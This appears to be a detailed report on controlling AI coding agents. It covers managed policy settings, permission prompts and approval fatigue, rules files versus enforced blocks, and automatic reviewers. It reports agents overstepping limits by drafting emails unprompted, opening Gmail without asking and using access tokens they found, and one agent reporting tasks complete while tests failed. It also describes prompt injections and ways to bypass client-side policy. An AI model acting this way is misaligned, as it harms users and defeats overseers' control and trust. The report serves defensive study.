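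When teams can override Copilot settings, a user who belongs to several teams gets the least restrictive value of each setting, which a security office could easily miss. If the research team may use any MCP server and the privacy team may use only two, someone in both may use any server, even while handling customers' records. Whoever manages team membership therefore also grants permissions. GitHub has a better way to account for local needs that the central office doesn't know about, which is to let all staff read the policy and propose changes to it, as they would with code.

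In bypass mode, which users also call YOLO mode, an agent runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages without asking. An administrator can disable this mode for everyone, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an equivalent control. Disabling it centralizes very little, because developers still decide on each request and lose only the option of approving everything in advance.

A switch that disables bypass mode is also harder to build than it looks. A July 2026 version of GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* noted that the switch blocked the command-line option for allowing everything but not the separate options for allowing all tools and all file paths. GitHub has since closed that gap, but disabling bypass mode still leaves Copilot's "assisted permissions" available, which let some operations run without manual approval. An administrator who wants a person to review every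 command has to know to use a second switch.

The same policy can have different effects in different agent programs. For example, one VS Code policy marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. With the editor's older agent program, the developer must then approve each use of the tool. With Copilot, the policy only removes the option to allow everything for the session, and a saved approval can still let the tool run. Microsoft tells administrators to test their policy by trying a harmless operation that it should block.

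### When the policy does not arrive

AWS checks service control policies (SCPs) on its own servers, so a customer's laptop never has to download them. A coding agent has to obtain its policy before it can enforce it, and its designers must choose what happens when the agent can't get the policy. The agent can run without restrictions, which engineers call failing open, or it can restrict or stop work, which they call failing closed.

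Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, also has a coding agent called CoCo. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* explains that CoCo reads its policy from a file on the user's machine. If the file contains an error, such as a typo, CoCo switches to a restricted mode so that a badly written policy doesn't silently allow everything. But if the file is missing, for example because the administrator never installed it, CoCo runs with no central restrictions.

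Copilot, Claude Code and Codex can download their policies and keep a copy for when the download fails. If there is no copy, Claude Code and Codex by default run without the server's policy, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026 version). Policies installed on the device can still apply.

| Agent program | If no policy arrives | If the policy or its copy is faulty |
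|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Can fall back on an older copy; a machine that never receives a policy file is not restricted by it | Disables bypass mode if the command-line program can't recognize the value of that setting |
| Claude Code | Uses its last copy; with none, starts without the server's policy and warns the user | Usually drops the faulty entries and applies the rest, with stricter values for some settings |
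| Codex (June 2026) | Uses a valid copy; with none, continues without the server's policy | Fetches the policy again if its copy is corrupted |
| CoCo | Runs without central restrictions | Enters restricted mode |

Administrators of Copilot and Claude Code can require a fresh policy at startup. Claude Code then exits if the download fails, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until it succeeds. This keeps agents from running under missing or outdated rules, but it also means that a policy server outage can block many developers at once. Suppose that 3,000 people use Claude Code, twenty of them are setting up new laptops, and the server is unreachable for the first two hours of the day. If a fresh policy is required, they could lose a combined 6,000 hours of access to the agent. With the default behavior, the twenty would have no server policy and everyone else would work under yesterday's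 rules.

For most of the imaginary company, those twenty laptops are a poor reason to stop everyone else. The IT department can install the essential restrictions on each laptop before handing it over, so they apply without a download. Failing closed makes more sense on the few machines whose agents can reach live customer data, because an agent running without limits for an hour could do more damage there than losing the agent for that hour.

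None of these safeguards is designed to stop a user who wants to avoid the policy. If a developer sets one variable to send Claude Code's requests to a different address, Claude Code also skips the policy download. Anthropic calls its server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says a user can bypass them on an unmanaged device without administrator rights.

### What a setting in one program cannot reach

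A setting that users cannot change still applies only to the programs that read it. When GitHub extended managed settings to its desktop app and cloud agent, it warned administrators that "Your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface" (GitHub, 2026). Varian's weakest link applies here to programs instead of teams.

A vendor's controls can miss some of its own products. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on Claude Code but never downloads the policy that administrators write for Claude Code in Anthropic's console. An automated job that signs in with an API key from a separate Anthropic organization doesn't receive it either. Copilot's list of forbidden MCP servers can't block GitHub's own built-in servers, just as AWS's service control policies can't restrict its service-linked roles.

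Credentials are a bigger problem. If the password for the customer database is on a developer's laptop, a Copilot rule against deletion doesn't stop that password from working in Claude Code, in a Python script or for anyone who steals it. Rules on command text are also as easy to get around in CoCo as in Claude Code. One of Snowflake's sample policies allows the command line but blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, yet a command that starts with "python" could delete the same files.

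CoCo also has a much stronger control, because the database enforces it. An administrator can make CoCo open every session in read-only mode and stop users from changing this. The database then rejects all but four kinds of statement, which only retrieve or describe data, and nothing can make that session writable again. But the restriction applies only to that session, so if the same person connects with another program, they have whatever access their account allows. To block deletions from every program, including ones the security office doesn't know about, an administrator has to remove the account's right to delete.

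A sandbox lies between these two, because an agent can't escape it by rewording a command. But the sandbox that Copilot's managed settings can require is local, so it doesn't contain MCP servers running on other machines. On Windows, as GitHub acknowledges, it also relies on programs to respect its network settings, which malicious software can ignore.

The rule against deleting production data therefore belongs in the database's permissions, with an SCP to protect the server and network rules to control which machines can connect. Managed settings suit decisions those systems can't express, such as which plugins an agent may load or whether a person sees a command before it runs. They are also useful against honest mistakes, which don't involve deliberately switching to another program to get around a restriction.

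### What users can specify for themselves

All of these controls serve administrators. Michael and Roesner, whose survey supplied earlier examples, asked what an individual user can specify. They found about 30 papers and systems by following citations from well-known work, then dropped nine that didn't concern tool-using agents, didn't let users set their own policy, or described nothing concrete. The remaining 21 date from 2024 to 2026 and include eight peer-reviewed publications. One author did most of the classifying, so other readers might classify some of them differently.

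Michael and Roesner classify systems by how they handle specification, derivation and enforcement. For specification, users may provide nothing, use ordinary language, choose from fixed menus or write a program. For derivation, a model may infer the policy or translate the user's words into rules, or the system may use the user's rule exactly as written. Enforcement can depend on the agent's own compliance, a second model, ordinary code or the user's answer to a prompt.

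A limit enforced by reliable code can still fail if an earlier step is unreliable. Suppose a user types "never delete live data", a model translates this into a list of databases, and ordinary code blocks deletion from the databases on the list. The code will work every time, but the agent can still delete data from any live database the model left off the list.

Twelve of the 21 proposals try to save users effort, eleven express policies in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgment. None does all three, but Michael and Roesner think a proposal could, because several do two. They also found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Being unable to do so would be a serious defect in a workplace where people change teams.

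To test the commercial products, the researchers set up five agents in clean environments: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. If users could grant an agent permissions, the researchers granted a few, such as access to an email account or a folder, and gave the agent tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the access and tried again. The products tended toward one of two extremes. Some constantly asked the user for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. The others usually relied on an automatic reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place, and showed the user little about when or why it had approved something.

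The Claude chatbot's unprompted email draft was an example of the second extreme. The researchers reproduced it at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Users could not turn the reviewer off, and the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it. Codex's reviewer was disclosed more openly and was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode had neither prompts nor settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking.

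These products change quickly, and the researchers could examine them only from the outside. They also started from the menus that a user can find, which probably makes the choice between constant prompts and an opaque reviewer look starker than it is for programmers. Codex users can write rules files that allow, require approval for or block particular commands, and Claude Code's allow and deny rules work similarly. Those rules offer a middle option, but only to people who know that the files exist and can predict which commands their agent will use.

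## Experiments on people who approve actions

When no allow or deny rule applies, most agent programs ask the user to approve the action. The person who knows the task then decides, which is the main attraction of local responsibility. But this works only if that person notices the prompt, understands it and sometimes says no. Researchers tested these assumptions on phone users years before coding agents existed.

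### What phone users noticed and understood

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android used to show before an app was installed, using an internet survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25.

For the laboratory study, the researchers met participants in a coffee shop and asked them to install a shopping-coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning that they worked on security. They noted whether each person looked at the list of permissions, then asked what had been on the screen. Of the 24 people they could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and ten didn't know it existed. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

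Understanding was worse. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. But people in the laboratory also struggled with a simpler question. Only 9 of 25 correctly said whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had done some Android programming.

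Five of the 25 knew about permissions and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues suggest that a minority like this could protect everyone else by writing critical reviews of intrusive apps. In Varian's terms, that would make vigilance a best-shot problem, where one careful person is enough. This doesn't carry over to coding agents, because each prompt is about one command in one developer's session, and nobody else sees it.

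People may ignore a permission screen and still care about what apps do. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million uses of permissions and took occasional screenshots when an app requested something sensitive, such as the user's location or text messages. Afterwards, participants looked at the screenshots, learned what the app had requested, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), usually because the app did not seem to need the data or because the data was private.

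Asking each time would have been impractical because apps requested these sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds on average. Asking only once is unreliable for a different reason: when the same person judged the same app and permission twice, the two answers agreed only 51% of the time. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers also accounted for whether the app was visible to the user at the time. A coding agent's "yes, and don't ask again" option likewise relies on the first answer suiting later cases.

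### How approval fatigue develops

Three of the ten people who knew about Android's list but ignored it said they used to read it. Developers describe the same change with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Because these answers are self-reported, they probably overstate how careful people are. A practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

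Some of this is habit, but not reading can also be a sensible choice for the individual. Suppose that a prompt takes 15 seconds to read and that one in 5,000 concerns a dangerous command. A developer would spend about 21 hours reading prompts for each dangerous command, and might still misjudge it. If that command would have deleted the customer database, the company would willingly pay for those 21 hours. A developer who expects to bear 1% of the loss has much less reason to spend them. Training developers to read prompts carefully does not change this difference in incentives.

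Paying attention to a prompt also helps little if the prompt omits important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. The paper analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear, with a few reports involving both. Fatigue can therefore lead users to turn prompts off.

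### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people approve something they should have refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual one in a routine prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

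The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them blocked the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
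| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the reviewer's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The two layers therefore didn't fail independently, contrary to the assumption in the earlier arithmetic. A person who sees only a few doubtful cases might pay more attention than these testers did, so the table doesn't show how well a combined system would work.

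The testers and the reviewer judged the same commands, so the gap between them can't come from one side having harder cases. Hiding the study's purpose also matters, because people who know a study is about dangerous commands will look for them. Every command was clearly dangerous, so approving one was a mistake rather than a difference of opinion.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Either way, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had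 a habit of approving, failed to understand the commands, or not cared.

The testers had some reason not to care, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and would have lost nothing if it were deleted. A developer might well do better when a command would erase a month of their own work. The experiment didn't measure how much better, so its 13.6% is weak evidence about the absolute rate in a real company.

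Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer or the testers blocked harmless commands in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic makes the reviewer and published the result while announcing that the reviewer would become the default. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of commands or the testers' indifference alone.

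For the company of 200 teams, the result weakens the case for using discipline as an incentive, since most people would have approved the same command. The company could still reasonably hold developers responsible for decisions they make when they have enough time and information, such as what access to give an agent.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 U.S. residents without software backgrounds, who received $10 each and took about 11 minutes. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for or authorized. For example, the assistant proposed to buy a $25 airport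 lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan compared three designs. In one, participants approved or refused every action. In another, an automatic reviewer let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant. In the third, participants first set four standing rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

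| | Approve each action | Reviewer plus person | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with the reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took time, so they did not reliably save time overall in so short a day.

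Participants mostly left the decision for later, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". This was reasonable for three of the categories. A ban on spending, for example, would have stopped the airport ride that the user needed. A ban in the private information category would have blocked only overreach, but participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" there too.

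Writing "ask" in a rule would have done little harm if participants had answered the prompts as strictly as the first group did. The rules blocked 31 of the 245 instances of overreach automatically, let 15 run and sent 199 to a prompt, where participants approved 133. If they had approved each kind of action at the first group's rate, they would have approved about 81, and the design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same share as when people approved each action.

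Some of that higher approval rate comes from selection, since people who wrote "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts and the more permissive participants did. But selection can't explain the lower blocking rate, which covers everyone in the group and includes the actions their "never" rules blocked. Yan did not test why the group approved so much, but one guess is that people who had written "ask me first" took the prompt as a sign that their rule was already protecting them. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company could not rely on its staff to report that such a system was failing.

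In the design with a reviewer, the reviewer correctly flagged all seven instances of overreach to the participant, but people then approved 46% of what it had flagged. The reviewer could only allow an action or ask about it. A reviewer that can block actions, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, can stop the overreach it detects without relying on a person's decision, but a person has to override it when it blocks an action by mistake.

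Assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more people for the self-written rules alone because that group was small. This could have distorted the comparison if the later recruits were more permissive. Without them, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, though only 16 people remained in the self-written rules group.

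### Why people blocked 60% in one study and 14% in the other

The difference in the number of prompts accounts for little of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 and some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50, but the testers blocked only 17% even early in their sessions.

Wording probably matters more, since users have to interpret a shell command but not a phrase like "Read your private messages". Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the information shown in a prompt affects people's judgments in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions led it to copy the raw invoices into the file. The request to send that file looked harmless because the auditor was an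 approved recipient.

Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 33%, and stating the combined effect of those steps reduced it to 24%, about 31 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. Even with the ordinary prompt, volunteers blocked 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

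Expertise doesn't explain the remaining difference, because the testers did worse than people with no software background. Participants' different roles may explain some of it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and gave them no other task. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to work on code, and each prompt interrupted that work.

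The testers also encountered danger far less often. They saw one dangerous command in a session of routine ones, whereas seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach and half of the requests to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were malicious. After two or three strange requests, a person has good reason to examine the next one. None of these experiments varied only how common the danger was, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

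The two percentages also measure different things. In Yan's study, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's blocking rate rises from 60% to 68%. People may approve overreach simply because they like the idea, but that is a much less plausible reason to approve a clearly dangerous command. The real gap in vigilance is therefore probably wider than the gap between the headline figures.

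A developer at the imaginary company has more in common with Anthropic's testers, because the prompts are frequent and technical, the danger is rare, and answering prompts isn't the developer's main job. The important difference is that the developer has something to lose. Until someone runs a similar experiment on developers working on their own projects, the company should not count on prompts to stop rare, serious mistakes.

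### Better prompts, fewer prompts and review of plans

Supporters of individual judgment can reply that these studies show problems with the prompts rather than with human judgment. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this. Most of the improvement came from giving people the instruction and the history. Stating the combined effect as well improved results by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, stating the effect did not help, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

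Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best one, so a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation may become the main risk when violations are rare. Their 12-decision sessions could not test this, so it is unknown whether the better prompt would still help in a developer's second month of using it.

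There is little evidence that people catch more problems when they are asked for approval less often, though this is the natural remedy for fatigue. Yan's reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10, seven of which concerned overreach, but people blocked no more overreach than when they had to approve everything. A day with 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. The early sessions in Anthropic's experiment suggest that fewer prompts would help only so much, since people who had seen few prompts still missed most of the danger. Salerno and colleagues also mention an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes that way.

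The remaining proposal is for people to review the agent's plan before it starts work, instead of reviewing each command. People seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, users may reject a plan because it designs a feature poorly, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

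*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effects of involving users in an agent's plans, with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Participants helped correct imperfect plans and errors in execution, but they sometimes made a plan worse. Being involved also did not bring their trust into line with whether the agent was right. He and colleagues think this may be because a wrong plan can look plausible.

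Software developers have similar trouble. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Reviewing the code instead of the plan is sensible when code is easy to revert, but it doesn't help when the plan includes deleting a database.

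Felder and colleagues then built a tool, Waypoint, which displays the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on or edit each part of the plan. Sixteen developers tried it alongside the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex. They felt more in control with Waypoint and commented more on how the software should behave and how to verify it, but they spent longer on the review. The experiment did not include a dangerous step for them to find, so how often developers would catch one in a plan remains untested.

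Even a careful review can cover only the agent's initial plan. Agents often depart from their plans, and a prompt injection can reach them after the user has approved the plan. For example, if an agent opens a malicious email an hour into its work, the approved plan would not have included the email's instructions.

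## Tests of written rules, automatic reviewers and hard blocks

If people seldom catch a dangerous step in a prompt or a plan, the company of 200 teams needs rules that don't depend on people noticing the danger. It can give the agent written rules, use a second model to review each action, or use software to block prohibited actions. Researchers tested all three methods in 2026, but mostly in separate experiments with different measures of success.

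### How many written rules have a control behind them

Developers write many of their security rules in CLAUDE.md, the rules file that Claude Code reads. For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and examined how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with an existing control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting. A control counted as a match only if it covered the same action, target, condition and approver as the written rule, without also blocking many safe actions.

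A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labeled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers. Under a strict standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). One practitioner also applied a looser standard, which accepted a control that could target the right command even if it couldn't express the rule's condition. Under that standard, 14.3% had a match. The estimates therefore range from about 4 to 16% mostly because they define a match differently.

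"Do not run rails credentials" has a matching built-in control because it names a command that a deny rule can block. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match because the built-in controls check commands and file paths and can't detect whether a file contains a secret. Rules with "never", "do not" and "always" had matches at similar rates, so the wording doesn't show which rules can be enforced, and Claude Code doesn't indicate this either. The imaginary company's rule against deleting production data would probably also have no match.

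Other controls may be able to enforce some of the remaining 84 to 96%, because Yan counted only controls inside Claude Code that need no extra code. That leaves out database permissions and programs that scan code for secrets. The model's own breakdown, which nobody checked, suggested that added code could test about half of the 870 rules and that 21% needed open-ended judgment. The keyword search missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. Also, 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and a company with a security office may write rules that are easier to enforce.

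### What one rules file did to four agents

A written rule that nothing enforces works only if the agent follows it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested this with a 278-word rules file and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). Dhuri published the predictions and analysis code before the experiment and turned off all permission prompts. The agents worked on small programming projects with no rules file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of the same length. Dhuri scored the code with hidden tests.

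Dhuri also exposed three of the agents to four temptations. In the first, a service rejected a request, but its documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In the second, a file the task didn't need contained a powerful access token near instructions for a destructive command. In the third, planted text told the agent to send its token elsewhere. In the fourth, a project file recommended an invented software package. For the first three, Dhuri could place a gate in front of the simulated service, using ordinary software that checked each request against a fixed list of forbidden ones.

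With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs (3 of 45 without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it). All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused them in three of those runs.

These numbers don't show whether the rules file changes what an agent does at a boundary. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left the gate on for every no-file and rules-file run at those three boundaries. Each group also had only 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the 20 that the published plan required for a verdict. Attempts were so rare that even a flawless experiment of this size would have revealed little. Showing that a rules file halves an attempt rate of 3 in 45 would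 take roughly 670 runs in each group.

One result does suggest that the rules file had an effect. OpenCode found and used an access token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The token never reached the service in the five runs with the rules file, which prohibited using credentials the agent had not been given for the task. The script error doesn't affect the comparison between no file and the rules file, because both groups ran behind the same gate. But the comparison covers only one agent and five runs per group, and in one of the runs with the rules file OpenCode still sent a found token to the destructive route, where the gate stopped it.

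The file's clearest effect was on ordinary work. Codex's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One line required an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, for any operation a caller might retry. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex added the key to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete while more than half of the hidden tests failed.

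Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also called for the strictest interpretation of unclear requirements. The fall is therefore good evidence that agents can interpret the same sentence differently, though it does little to show that they disobey written rules. A security office that installs one file on every machine would have to test it with every agent its teams use.

Rules can also conflict within a single agent. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) examines an agent that exceeded its authority. Its guidelines at the time included instructions to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about" and to "be resourceful before asking". No software ranked these instructions, and neither mentioned installing programs.

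### Does the content of a rules file matter?

A much larger experiment raises doubts about whether agents respond to the content of their rules at all. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code more than 5,000 times on real bug reports, using rules from 679 public files. On 58 tasks of medium difficulty, it solved 50.0% with no rules and 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rules from files picked at random. Rules meant for a different kind of programming worked about as well as relevant ones.

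Zhang and colleagues suggest that any list of rules prompts the agent to work more carefully, but the gain is doubtful. They compared all seven sets of rules with one baseline of 50.0%. When they averaged three runs of the same tasks without rules, the agent solved 60.3%, and five of the seven sets did no better than that.

The paper's title refers to another result, and "guardrail" there means a written prohibition that software doesn't enforce. The researchers removed 18 rules one at a time. The success rate fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three rules, all of them prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four others, all positive instructions such as "follow code style". Codex's trouble with the idempotency rule, also a positive instruction, fits this pattern. But the pattern is based on seven rules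 and 35 tasks, and it disappears if the threshold is 10 points.

None of these figures measures whether agents follow the rules. A rules file may help an agent fix more bugs by making it more careful, but the agent may still delete a database even if the file prohibits it.

### The same check as advice and as a block

*EviACT* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison of advice with enforcement. It tested two versions of a bug-fixing agent on 300 real bugs, using the same model, prompts and checks. In one version, the agent received the result of each check, such as whether its code compiled, but could continue even if it failed. In the other, it had to pass each check before continuing. The agent fixed 72.7% of the bugs with advice and 81.0% with enforcement, and the average cost per bug fell from 3.4 cents to 1 cent. Since the agent saw the check results in both versions, the gain probably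 came from not being able to ignore them.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar difference for a limit of 30 iterations per phase of work. When the limit was only an instruction to Claude Code, phases frequently exceeded it, and one reached 67 iterations. No phase exceeded the limit when another program enforced it. The two programs also differed in other ways, and the one without enforcement finished sooner and cost less.

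Neither experiment involved a security rule. Compiling code and counting iterations are also unusually easy to check, so the results show the advantage of enforcement only for rules whose violations software can detect.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

An automatic reviewer can apply rules that are too vague for ordinary software, because it reads prose as the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes one. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which developers can inspect and undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

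The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model considers the same material again, reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is used only for the few that look suspicious.

The reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer, and removes web pages, file contents and other results because they may contain prompt injections. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer. A separate scanner checks incoming material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

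Under this restriction, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or guessed. But the reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic's engineers showed it everything. It missed the least when they showed it only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. By August, Anthropic had added selected facts to the reviewer's input, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

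After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return control to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops.

### Who can change the reviewer's rules

Anthropic writes the part of the reviewer's instructions that explains how to work out an action's real effect and what counts as the user's consent. Customers can't change this part, but they can edit three others: the places the company trusts, the actions to block, and the exceptions. By default, the only trusted place is the repository the user is working in, and there are more than 20 rules on what to block. A company would need to add its own storage and code servers to the trusted places, or the reviewer might mistake an internal backup for a leak.

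Anthropic warns administrators that a developer can add an exception that overrides an organization's ordinary block rule, so in this system the rule is only a default. A company can also add "hard denies", which the reviewer is supposed to uphold even if the user asks for the action. But a hard deny still depends on the reviewer to recognize the action, and a developer can get around it by leaving the reviewed mode or running the command personally. Deny rules in managed settings are firmer because, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code checks them before it consults the reviewer.

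Codex gives employers more control over the reviewer than Claude Code does. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox, while the sandbox's limits stay in force. Companies can replace the organization-specific part of the reviewer's policy, and their version takes precedence over a user's. A company rule such as "do not upload design documents" could therefore override a developer's policy in Codex, while a developer's exception could override the same rule in Claude Code.

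### How often reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but overestimated how much the user had authorized. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" is asking for a tidier code submission but hasn't clearly authorized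 overwriting its history. The engineers hadn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that solved this without causing worse problems.

OpenAI's published figures mostly measure convenience. In a March 2026 sample of its own staff's work, its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that only about 8% of actions needed a review. OpenAI also reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer than in manual mode. To test safety, OpenAI relied partly on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

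In the summer of 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic published the results in August. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test included attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the reviewer also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. It caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

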